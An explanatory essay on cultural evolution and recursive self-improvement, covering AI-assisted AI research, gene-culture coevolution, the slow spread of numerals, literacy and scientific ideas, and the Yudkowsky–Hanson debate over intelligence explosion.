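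Ordinary work may benefit less from a better model. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a study by Yining Hua of Harvard of what happened when a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026. Most of its users went back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the amount of their work that projects accepted barely changed. Starting to use a coding agent made far more difference than which model people used. The study is observational, and a project may be slow to accept work for reasons no model can fix, such as a shortage of reviewers.

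### When the tool is AI and the task is building AI

AI companies now have something like Engelbart's arrangement, because their staff use AI models to develop newer models. They also give some research tasks to agents that work without human help, but most of the evidence so far is about people and AI working together.

Output is again a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note summarised in METR's *Notas de investigación*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large effect, but the implied minimum gain is much smaller than the eightfold rise in code because extra code is worth less when it takes so little effort to write.

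*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study by METR, from August to October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

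The estimate is much less precise than "twice" suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

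If the estimate is roughly right, people at Anthropic did get better at improving their tools, which nobody could show for Engelbart's team. But the doubled pace doesn't give a value for k, just as AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time didn't, because nobody yet knows how much more the next models will help as a result.

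## Did culture change the genes that build human brains?

Numerals, schools and computers changed what people could do with their brains without much changing the brains babies are born with. But culture also affects who survives and has children, which can change a population's genes over many generations. Those genetic changes may in turn affect what people eat, do or learn. Biologists call this two-way process gene-culture coevolution. The evidence for it is good for milk digestion but mostly indirect for the brain.

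### Milk first, genes later

Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people stop making much lactase in childhood, and drinking a lot of fresh milk can then give them cramps or diarrhoea. People with lactase persistence keep making the enzyme as adults. In Europe this depends mainly on one changed letter of DNA near the lactase gene, and inheriting that change from one parent is enough.

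In the usual account, people with this variant got more nourishment from milk and had more surviving children. As the variant spread, people relied more on milk, which made the variant more useful. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) tested this account using nearly 7,000 traces of animal fat in broken pots from 554 sites. Milk use was widespread in Europe from the time of the first farmers, when hardly anybody had the variant. The earliest known carrier lived around 4650 BCE, and the variant was not common until about 2000 BCE. People without it could still drink modest amounts of milk, or make yogurt and cheese, which contain less lactose (*Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*).

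Even strong selection takes a long time to make a rare variant common. The 2022 study estimated the variant's advantage at between 1.1% and 1.7% per generation. In the simplest model, an advantage of 1.5% multiplies the ratio of variant to ordinary copies by 1.015 each generation. For the variant to go from 1% of copies to 50%, that ratio has to grow 99-fold, which takes about 310 generations, or 8,600 years.

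The amount of milk people used does not explain when and where the variant spread. It predicted the ancient DNA no better than assuming that selection had been the same everywhere since farming began. The variant also makes little difference today. Among 333,000 British adults, 92% of those without the variant and 93% of those with it mainly used cow's milk, and it made no meaningful difference to how many children people had.

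The researchers therefore suggest that lactose was dangerous mainly in bad times. During a famine, people who had run out of other food would drink fresh milk, and the diarrhoea that is unpleasant for a healthy adult can kill a starving one. Infections would have made the loss of fluid more dangerous. The researchers used sudden rises and falls in population as a stand-in for famine, and the density of settlement as a stand-in for infection. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if selection followed the population changes than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

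These are indirect measures of hunger and disease, and selection that varied with sunlight also explained the data better than constant selection. That fits an older theory that milk helped people in dark northern countries get enough calcium when they were short of vitamin D. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* also leans towards the calcium explanation, because genes related to vitamin D show signs of selection in the same period.

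A dairy culture doesn't always produce this kind of selection. South Asia produces more milk than any other region. Yet in *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025) found that the variant is about as common in most South Asian populations as their share of ancestry from Steppe herders would predict. The exceptions were the only two herding groups in the sample, the Toda and the Gujjar, about 90% of whom have lactase persistence.

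*Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) reports that in Europe, selection on the gene variant that lets adults digest milk was strong until about 100 generations ago and then faded. So culture changed human genes in this case, but the variant seems to have had only a weak effect on culture, since milk use was high before the variant spread and did not grow along with it.

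### Did cooking shrink the gut?

Henrich also attributes humans' short colons, small stomachs, weak jaws and small teeth to fire and cooking, because cooked food needs less chewing and digesting. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that a smaller gut could have left more energy for a larger brain, since both organs use a lot of it.

The idea is plausible, but guts don't fossilise and old fires are hard to identify. Clear signs of regular fire use become common only in the last 400,000 years or so, long after brains had started to grow. People may also have softened food by cutting and pounding it. In 2011, Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species and found no general tendency for species with larger brains to have smaller guts. Cooking may well have changed human digestion, but its role in brain growth is much less certain than the effect of dairying on the lactase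 gene.

### A simulation of brains and knowledge

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) proposes that brains grew because they let animals store and manage useful knowledge, which animals can work out alone or learn from others. Brains use a lot of energy, take a long time to develop and make birth harder, so a bigger one is worth having only if the animal has useful knowledge to store in it. For humans, the paper adds that accumulated knowledge favoured larger brains, which in turn let people accumulate more.

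They built a computer simulation to find out when this could happen. It starts with 50 groups of ten individuals who have small brains, know nothing and learn only by themselves. Each individual inherits a brain size, a tendency to learn from others, a tendency to learn from adults other than its parent, and some skill at picking the knowledgeable ones. Mutations occasionally change these traits. Every generation then goes through the same stages:

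1. **Birth:** Groups that know more can support more members, and in some versions the best-informed individuals have more offspring.
2. **Early learning:** The young learn alone or copy their parent.
3. **Later learning:** Some learn again, either alone or from other adults. Social learning at this stage stands for a longer childhood.
4. **Migration:** One in ten moves to another group.
5. **Survival:** The risk of death rises with the square of brain size and falls with knowledge. An individual with an empty brain of 50 units has a 25% chance of dying before it reproduces. At 100 units, death is certain.

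Suppose a learner with a brain size of 50 can usually work out 25 units of knowledge alone, and that copying preserves 90% of what the other individual knows. Copying a parent who knows 20 units yields 18, which is worse than learning alone, but copying one who knows 40 yields 36. Social learning is therefore better only once somebody has built up enough knowledge to copy. From then on, knowledge can grow through lucky copying errors, as in Henrich's model of crafts. Knowledge can't exceed brain size, so as it approaches that limit, mutants with larger brains begin to do better.

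Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years, under a wide range of conditions. They counted culture as cumulative if an average individual had less than a 0.1% chance of working out alone what its group typically knew. Cumulative culture rarely evolved. If everyone started as a solitary learner, copying had to be almost perfect, though about 85% accuracy could be enough if social learning was already common. The environment had to make knowledge useful enough to offset the burden of the brain. Individuals had to be good enough at learning alone to produce something worth copying, but not so good that copying was pointless. Births also had to be spread fairly evenly across the population. When a few knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, brains grew fast at first, but the population filled up with similar solitary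 learners and often died out.

The researchers compared the species that evolved in the simulation with real primates. The table gives correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Relationship | Simulated species that mainly learn socially | Real primates |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | 0.69 (0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry) |
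| Brain size and length of childhood | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of childhood | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Biologists already knew about the primate correlations, so reproducing them is a weaker test than predicting something new. The childhood results are also weaker than they look, because the simulation linked childhood to brain size only among species that relied almost entirely on social learning. Among species that relied on it moderately, which the researchers compare to chimpanzees and capuchins, the correlation was −0.08. The researchers point out that their measure is closer to adolescence than to childhood as a whole, which is a fair explanation but leaves the prediction largely untested.

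The evidence better supports another prediction, that brain size and group size should be less closely linked in animals that learn little from each other. The link exists in primates but not in hoofed mammals or carnivores.

The simulation also keeps copying accuracy fixed, although Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that it would have increased through evolution. It therefore leaves out one of the main ways the loop could have improved the abilities that drive it.

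### Other reasons for a bigger brain

According to the social brain hypothesis, primates needed bigger brains to keep track of relationships in larger groups. A Machiavellian version holds that individuals who could outwit their rivals had more offspring, so the rivals' descendants needed to be cleverer too. Others think the main pressure came from finding food. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite González-Forero and Gardner's model of the brain's energy needs, in which humans emerge when about 60% of the challenges are ecological, 30% involve cooperation and 10% involve competition between groups.

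*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* identifies the Machiavellian and cultural accounts as the two main ones that could explain runaway brain growth, and tests what each implies about psychology. Henrich reports that when children can use their understanding of other minds either to learn from a partner or to manipulate one, they prefer to learn, even when they lose something by doing so. The finding favours the cultural account, but the behaviour of modern children is weak evidence about what happened two million years ago.

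These explanations can also be true together. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that the cultural loop could run on any skill that is hard to learn and helps people reproduce, possibly including deceiving rivals or attracting mates. Heyes's view that culture needed only small genetic changes to get started is harder to reconcile with a theory that culture drove large ones, though a bigger general-purpose brain would fit her view better than a set of new instincts.

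### Why a loop through genes is slow

Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of selection with a simple formula:

R = h²S

S is how far the parents' average lies above the population's, counting each parent once for every child. The heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If the heritability is 0.5 and parents are 0.02 standard deviations above average, R is 0.01 standard deviations. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation takes 100 generations, or 2,900 years if each lasts 29 years.

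The example assumes that selection pushes in the same direction throughout, which it seldom does. Brain size grew far more slowly, from about 450 millilitres to 1,400 over three million years. Over those 120,000 generations, the average increase was less than a hundredth of a millilitre per generation. Yudkowsky's premise that natural selection stayed roughly constant while human knowledge grew rapidly is therefore reasonable for the last few thousand years, but less so for the whole history of culture.

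### Are human brains getting smaller?

Human brains had reached their present size range by about 300,000 years ago, so culture cannot have caused a large increase in brain size during most of our species' history. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that difficult births limited further growth, and that people then found other ways to hold more knowledge, such as dividing it among specialists and spending longer in education.

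They also cite evidence that brains have shrunk over the last 10,000 to 20,000 years, though bodies shrank as well. In their simulation, brains shrink for a while when social learners replace solitary ones, because copying requires a smaller brain than working things out. The simulation matches the evidence only loosely at best, since people had depended on culture for far longer than 20,000 years.

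In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues used nearly 1,000 skulls to argue that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by the group. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the next year and found no such decline. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last century and very few from around the time of the proposed decline. DeSilva's team replied that brains did shrink, and that the open questions were when and why. The sample is too uneven to date a small change to within a few thousand years.

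### What ancient DNA shows

DNA from ancient skeletons lets geneticists track a variant's frequency over time directly. In the largest study so far, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in the last 18,000 years. A variant can become common without selection if people who carry it move into a region. So for each variant, the researchers tested whether knowing when people lived helped to predict its frequency after accounting for how they were related. An apparent dramatic change in genetic predictors of height disappeared after this correction.

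Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99% likely. Colbran and colleagues, who set a stricter threshold, found only 24 in Europe. The strongest signals in Akbari's data tend to involve immunity. Selection on such traits intensified in the Bronze Age, plausibly because of new diets, larger populations and closer contact with animals. Variants with strong evidence of selection were no more likely than others to affect mental traits.

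Small changes in many variants at once are still possible. Geneticists look for these with a polygenic score, which adds up a person's variants and weights each by its link to some trait in people today. Over ten thousand years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Nearly all of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago. The variants linked to brain volume showed no sign of selection.

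The 0.74 is a change in the score, and reading it as a change in ancient people's ability would greatly overestimate the difference. If the score accounts for a tenth of the variation in test results today, one standard deviation in the score corresponds to 0.32 standard deviations in results (the square root of 0.1). The change of 0.74 then corresponds to 0.23, or about 3.5 IQ points, which is as much as the Flynn effect added in 12 years. Even this small figure assumes that the variants had the same effect in a Bronze Age village as they do in people who have been to school. The score also misses many relevant variants, so the true genetic change could be larger or smaller.

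Akbari and colleagues stress that nobody could have measured years of schooling in a society without writing. Selection may have favoured some other trait, and many of the same variants are linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. Parents' genes also affect the home in which a child grows up, which accounts for part of the link between genes and schooling. When the researchers used estimates that separate out this influence, the schooling score still rose, but the evidence for the rise was much weaker.

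The signal for schooling reappeared when they used variants identified in East Asian populations, so migration within West Eurasia is unlikely to have produced it. But polygenic scores lose accuracy outside the population in which researchers developed them, partly because the same marker can be near different variants elsewhere. They can't show which of two populations, or two distant periods, had the greater genetic potential. This study also provides no evidence about what happened in Africa, the Americas or most of Asia.

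### Has culture overtaken genes?

In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that culture now adapts faster than genes and increasingly replaces genetic adaptation. People can copy a good solution from anyone within a few years, while a useful gene spreads only through its carriers' descendants. Once culture solves a problem, natural selection on the relevant genes weakens. Spectacles make poor eyesight less of a handicap, for example, and caesarean sections save babies whose heads are too large for an ordinary birth. Waring and Wood think humans are shifting from genes to culture as their main form of inheritance, and from individuals to culturally organised groups as the main units that evolve.

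The breeder's equation strongly supports the claim about speed, and energy use also illustrates it. In *Scaling the human niche*, Hamilton (2025) finds that industrial life has hardly changed how much energy the human body uses, while total energy use in the United States reached 9,500 watts per person in 2014, more than a hundred times what a resting body needs.

The claim that culture displaces genetic adaptation is harder to reconcile with the ancient DNA. For most of the last 10,000 years, farming and crowded settlements seem to have created new selection on genes, especially immune genes, because they brought diseases that people had no vaccines or clean water to control. Medicine and sanitation have probably weakened that selection since. But culture can also affect genes by changing who has children. Akbari and colleagues cite evidence from Iceland that selection lowered the genetic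 score for years of schooling over the last century, the opposite of the long-term trend.

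## How long does a new way of thinking take to spread?

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) tested whether culture changes faster than living things evolve. He compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the depth of pit houses, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Both kinds of change look slower when measured over longer periods, partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out, so he compared them over equal intervals.

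| Interval | Typical change in an animal's measurements | Typical change in an artefact's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Artefacts also changed faster per generation, assuming a human generation lasts 20 years. Armand Leroi and colleagues later found that modern cultural products, such as songs and cars, change about as fast as some animals do. Perreault objected in an interview with Inside Science that those animals have generations of about a year. He thinks the useful comparison is with a species that reproduces as slowly as humans.

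But changes in the size of arrowheads don't measure how fast a new skill spreads. A potter can start making thinner pots tomorrow, whereas someone who has never read has to learn from the beginning. Some skills also barely change. Perreault notes that Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

### Why skills travel more slowly than news

A medieval merchant could hear about the new Hindu-Arabic numerals in an afternoon, but he had to practise before he could rely on them for his accounts. Every learner faces this delay, because nobody inherits the skill.

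The time it takes pupils to become teachers also slows the spread. Suppose a region has one teacher of the new arithmetic, who runs a two-year course, and one pupil from each class becomes a teacher straight away. The number of teachers then doubles every two years and passes 1,000 after 20 years. If the pupils are children who can't start teaching until ten years after they finish the course, reaching 1,000 teachers takes about 60 years.

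Finally, if adults keep to the old way, the new one spreads only as trained children grow up and replace them. Suppose adult life lasts 50 years and only children learn the new skill. Even with enough teachers for every child, it takes 25 years after the first trained children grow up for half of all adults to have the skill, and 50 years for all of them to have it.

### From Pisa to northern Europe

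After Fibonacci explained Hindu-Arabic numerals in 1202, Italian merchants were the first Europeans to adopt them widely. The Economic History Society's *The spread of Hindu-Arabic numerals in the tradition of European practical mathematics* attributes this to commerce, because merchant-bankers had to calculate interest and exchange rates. They could already read and do sums, so they only had to replace one method with another. The numerals became part of their required training, and the first practical manuals appeared in central Italy by the late thirteenth century.

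Italian cities also had teachers early on. The chronicler Giovanni Villani wrote that in the 1330s between 1,000 and 1,200 boys in Florence were learning commercial arithmetic in six schools. Cheap paper helped too, because it let people calculate in ink instead of on a dust board and keep a record of their steps.

In 1299 the Florentine money-changers' guild forbade its members to use the new Hindu-Arabic numerals in their account books. Historians usually attribute the ban to fear of fraud, since one stroke of a pen turns a 0 into a 6 or a 9. Roman numerals were harder to alter, and everyone who might inspect the books could already read them.

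Danna compiled a database of more than 1,200 arithmetic manuals for *Figuring Out* (2021) to trace the spread of Hindu-Arabic numerals across Europe. The numerals took nearly three centuries to become established in northern Europe, and Danna found that they did not follow the routes of sea trade. Ships carried goods and news quickly, so this pattern suggests that the skill depended on having teachers nearby. Danna's *The spread of Hindu-Arabic numerals among practitioners in Italy and England* notes that England adopted the numerals late. Printers produced arithmetic books from the 1470s, and the spread of manuals accelerated sharply in the sixteenth century. Smith and Karpinski wrote in *The Hindu-Arabic Numerals* (1911) that the numerals had been generally accepted in commerce for only the previous four centuries.

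Old people who refused to change can explain only a small part of this delay. Three centuries is about six adult lives of 50 years each, so every merchant who had learned the old method in 1202 was dead long before the numerals took hold in the north. Young people kept learning the old method because their teachers taught it and their customers used it.

### Two centuries of learning to read

By the usual estimates, about 12% of the world's adults could read and write in 1820, 42% in 1960 and 86% in 2015. The early figures are rough, because historians have to rely on sources such as signatures, and a person who can sign may not be able to read a newspaper.

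World literacy rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year before 1960 and 0.8 points a year afterwards. If adult life lasts 50 years, teaching every child to read would raise literacy by two points a year. The actual rise was much slower, so literacy was held back mainly because many children were not learning to read, and only secondarily because older people had never learned.

Printing had made books cheaper centuries earlier, but for a child to learn to read, a farm family also needed a school nearby and had to manage without the child's work. Compulsory schooling dealt with part of this problem by making governments provide places and parents send their children, though literacy sometimes began rising earlier. In England, the share of people who signed the marriage register with a mark instead of their name fell from about 40% in 1840 to under a quarter by 1871, before school was compulsory.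 The law then mainly reached families that voluntary schooling had missed, and the share fell to about 3% by 1900.

Adults can learn much faster when a government concentrates on teaching them. In 1961 Cuba sent out more than 250,000 people, many of them teenagers, to teach reading, and by the government's count about 700,000 adults became literate within the year. There were fewer than three learners per teacher, so the usual shortage of teachers disappeared. But the standard was basic. Learners showed they had met it by writing a short letter to Fidel Castro, which takes far less skill than a job that depends on reading.

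### Does science advance as its opponents die?

Scientists are a harder test of the replacement delay, because they are trained to change their minds in response to evidence. The physicist Max Planck thought they seldom did. In a passage often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time", he wrote that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar ...", not because the opponents are persuaded.

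Planck's own example fits the claim badly. He was thinking of the resistance to his early work on heat, but his account suggests that scientists accepted it within little more than ten years. One leading opponent, Wilhelm Ostwald, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win people over, was 14 years older.

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Max Planck's claim that a new theory spreads as its opponents die. They studied how British scientists received evolution after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The journal Hektoen International describes a sample of 78 scientists whose written opinions cover the years to 1869. A large majority had accepted the theory by then, and among them age had no relation to how soon they did so. The few who still rejected it were almost ten years older on average than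 those who had accepted it. This supports Planck's claim about the last opponents, but most of the scientists accepted the theory while those opponents were still alive.

Older scientists can adopt a new theory before younger ones do. Peter Messeri's 1988 study of plate tectonics followed 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s and early 1970s. The few who accepted the idea of a moving crust by 1963 had been working 19 years longer, on average, than those who had not. The difference reversed only after strong evidence appeared in 1966 and 1967 and opinion began to shift. Messeri argues that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, and that senior scientists have less to lose. Most earth scientists had accepted plate tectonics by the early 1970s, far too soon for the deaths of older scientists to explain the change.

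All these cases involve theories that were eventually accepted. If powerful scientists blocked a good idea so completely that nobody remembers it, none of these studies would include it.

### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Another approach is to look at what happens to a field when one of its leaders dies early. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States and identified 452 who died while still active between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61.

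For each of these stars, software grouped papers on similar subjects into small subfields. The researchers compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive. Both groups had been developing in the same way before the deaths, so a later difference between them is good evidence of the deaths' effect.

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death, relative to similar subfields |
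|---|---|
| By the star's past collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| All papers | About +5%, not clearly different from zero |

These figures exclude the star's own papers. The extra papers came mostly from scientists who had worked in other fields, not from the star's rivals. They addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere.

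The stars probably hadn't been blocking newcomers through control of grants or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist on their own subject. In support of this, outsiders published 13% more papers after the death of a star with an above-median number of citations, and a statistically uncertain 4% more after the death of a less cited one.

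Collaborators may have acted as gatekeepers after a star scientist's death. Among the subfields of the most cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had served on funding panels, but did not detectably rise where more had served. These are only correlations, because subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in other ways.

The study gives little support to the idea that old scientists are stubborn. It didn't measure what the stars believed or whether they rejected anyone's ideas. The effect also came mostly from stars who died relatively young, and was small and uncertain for older ones, although older stars may already have had less influence. The newcomers were not necessarily young, and many had moved from another subject. Their total output didn't rise, so part of each subfield's gain was work that would otherwise have gone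 to other subfields. The new papers usually didn't overturn earlier work. The deaths changed who worked on a question and which ideas they brought to it, which matters for progress but is not what Planck described.

### Do scientists become less original with age?

Recent studies have much larger samples but weaker measures. In 2026 Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* that among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a highly "disruptive" paper fell steadily with career age. They measured disruption by whether later papers cite a paper alone or together with the work it cites:

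D = (papers citing only it − papers citing both it and its references) ÷ (all papers citing it, its references or both)

If two later papers cite only the original paper, one cites both the original and its references, and none cites only the references, the disruption index D is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, note that nobody would call a paper with three citations a breakthrough on that basis. They also ranked countries using Cui and colleagues' data. Iraq and Nigeria came top, with more than 55% of their papers counted as disruptive. The figure for China was 27%, though its scientists had about the same average career age. The index probably reflects local citation habits as well as new ideas.

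Cui and colleagues also argued that the end of mandatory retirement for American academics in 1994 caused scientists there to cite older work than their British counterparts. This is poor evidence for forcing anyone to retire, because the difference was only about three or four months and was statistically significant in just two years, 1998 and 1999. Larrègue and Gingras add that references have been getting older in both countries for decades.

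*The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) used the same index but divided scientists by how readily they moved into new fields. When the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon doubled his number of papers, the number of fields he had worked in typically grew by about 65%, compared with 17% for a specialist physicist in the study. Disruption scores declined with age in both groups, but generalists late in their careers scored about as high as specialists at the start of theirs. The index's flaws affect this result too, and people who are more inventive to begin with may move between fields more. Still, age alone is a poor explanation for the scores when people of the same age differ this much.

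Citation studies give mixed evidence on whether older scientists keep up with new work. According to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008), professors cite steadily older literature after they pass 40. But *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) concludes that senior authors in general don't fall behind their juniors, although they cite more of the older foundational works.

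*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* tracks when new terms appear in the text of biomedical papers, rather than relying on citations. Younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, and the teams most likely to do so had a young first author and an experienced last author, usually the head of the laboratory. These teams built on new ideas more often than teams of only young researchers, which suggests that older scientists do not mainly hold science back.

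### When adults can switch

Adults can change within a few years when they already have most of the necessary skills. Geologists who accepted plate tectonics could keep their instruments and most of their methods, and an Italian banker who adopted Hindu-Arabic numerals already understood interest. It also helps if a person can benefit from switching before others have switched. A banker could work out an exchange rate with the new numerals and still write the result in Roman numerals for the guild.

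Generational turnover limits how fast a skill can spread when learning it takes years of practice that working adults can't spare. If schools teach every child to read but offer nothing to adults, national literacy can rise only as fast as one generation replaces another. Turnover can also matter when a few established people shape a field, as the deaths of star scientists suggest, even if nobody deliberately keeps newcomers out.

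Numerals and literacy, however, were still spreading after many generations. Generational turnover spreads a new skill only if someone teaches it to the young, and for most of the time since 1202 there were too few teachers, or too few families with a reason to pay them.

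## Were writing, science and other cultural inventions recursive self-improvement?

Numerals and literacy spread slowly, but they changed how the people who had them could work on the next improvement. For example, Stevin could borrow his signs for decimals only because earlier algebraists had written theirs down. Some writers conclude that humanity has been improving itself recursively for thousands of years. Yudkowsky rejected this in 2008, and his blog debate with Hanson about it contains most of the arguments that people still use.

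### A jumper who never changes legs

Yudkowsky describes natural selection and human thought as optimisation processes, which find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. If you jumble a car's parts at random, for example, you will almost never get something that travels. Natural selection produced cats, but the evolution of cats didn't change how natural selection works. Yudkowsky calls a part that does the optimising but stays the same a "protected level". Sex was one of the few exceptions in biology, because it let selection combine useful genes from different parents.

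He thinks human history has much the same structure. Each discovery opens the way to others, so progress speeds up, but the brains that make the discoveries have the same parts as those of the first farmers. He compares this to a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, but "the jumper doesn't change its legs". Science does teach people how to think, but he considers its effect on the brain shallow. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, did not make its discoverer think that way, and telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas would not make it a scientist.

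Yudkowsky divides the work behind any human achievement into five levels.

| Level | What it consists of in humans |
|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain |
| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms, which people can't observe in themselves |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to find things out, such as science and mathematics |
| Knowledge | How gravity works, or how much weight steel can bear |
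| Object | A particular problem, such as building a bridge |

Changes to higher levels should have larger effects, because all the levels below depend on them. On Yudkowsky's account, culture has changed the bottom three levels and hardly touched the top two. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing memories, and the AI itself uses the old one. By solving this seemingly ordinary object-level problem, the AI can redesign its own cognitive level, as natural selection did for humans. Yudkowsky reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this. Such an AI would still depend on things it couldn't change, such as the laws of physics, but they wouldn't be doing the optimising.

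Human brains were less protected from cultural change than Yudkowsky's five levels suggest. Dependence on culture may have favoured genes for larger brains, although the evidence is mostly indirect and the process took hundreds of thousands of years. Learning to read gives the brain a specialised response to print that illiterate people lack. If Heyes is right, children also learn from other people how to imitate and how to infer what others are thinking, which would be a cultural change to the cognitive level. But people still cannot freely redesign their brains. Nobody can install a better memory in an adult, and children build these abilities using inherited capacities for memory and learning.

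### Reinvesting the interest

To show what closing the loop would change, Yudkowsky uses the example of a bond. Say a $100 bond pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, she has received $300 after 30 years and still has one bond. If she uses it to buy more bonds at the same rate, she has $1,745 worth. In the first case, the total she has received depends only on how much time has passed:

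y = f(t), which for the bond is y = mt

In the second, the speed of growth depends on how much has already built up:

dy/dt = f(y), which for the bond is dy/dt = my

Starting from y = 1, the second equation gives y = e^(mt), or compound growth.

In Yudkowsky's account of history, a roughly constant process of natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, and roughly constant brains then made knowledge grow exponentially or a little faster. A self-rewriting AI would use its knowledge to improve the intelligence that produced it. He expected a weak AI to find a few improvements and then stall, like the compiler that never gets more than 25% faster. He expected a stronger one to find improvements that led to still more, so that its abilities would explode. He thought any outcome in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

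Yudkowsky didn't claim that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, and the equations alone don't support his conclusion. The reinvested bond grows by 10% a year for as long as it lasts, so it neither stalls nor explodes. Suppose the speed of growth is proportional to y^a. When a is 1, y grows at a steady percentage rate. When a is ½, y eventually grows roughly as the square of time, so growth never stops but its percentage rate keeps falling. y reaches infinity at a definite date only when a is above 1. Every value of a between 0 and 1 therefore gives something between Yudkowsky's two outcomes.

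Forethought points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by a finite date, and that it can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Part of Yudkowsky's argument was that it would be a coincidence if an AI improved at a speed that seemed normal to humans. That is plausible, but it depends on his reading of history, which Hanson disputed.

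### Did history speed up at the right moments?

Hanson drew a testable ranking from Yudkowsky's view. New optimisers, such as natural selection or human culture, should have raised growth rates the most. Changes to how an optimiser works, such as cells and sex in biology or writing and science in human history, should have raised them less. Ordinary inventions that lead to others should have raised them least.

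Hanson first looked at the fossil record, using a list of five major events: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, bacteria that formed filaments 3.5 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sex among complex cells 1.1 billion years ago and animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of these belong in the second rank and none in the first, and the arrival of human culture is far less noticeable in the record than any of them. He admitted that fossils are too patchy for a strong test.

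Hanson identifies the last three big accelerations as the arrival of humans, farming and industry. They raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's view seems to imply that the first was much the largest. His view also seems to imply that writing led to farming and scientific thinking led to industry. Hanson found it implausible that writing caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He thought it more likely that people had finally learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without achieving much, so Hanson guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

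The dates support Hanson on farming more strongly than he claimed. He said that writing and farming began at roughly the same time, but farming villages are more than 5,000 years older than Mesopotamian writing. His case on industry is weaker, because organised experimental science came first and a network of specialists is partly a way of organising the search for knowledge. Yudkowsky later listed professional specialisation alongside science as metaknowledge, so he and Hanson differ less on this point than they seem to.

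Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't thought of farming when considering major innovations. He thought sowing seeds had no direct effect on how people made improvements, but it eventually led to a hundred times as many people, perhaps thinking slightly worse because they were badly fed. Tax collectors took their surplus crops, which supported governments, cities and specialists, and people in cities invented writing. An ordinary invention had thus indirectly affected the people making improvements. In Henrich's model, a hundred times as many learners adds 4.6β to the change in skill per generation, but only if they all learn from one another.

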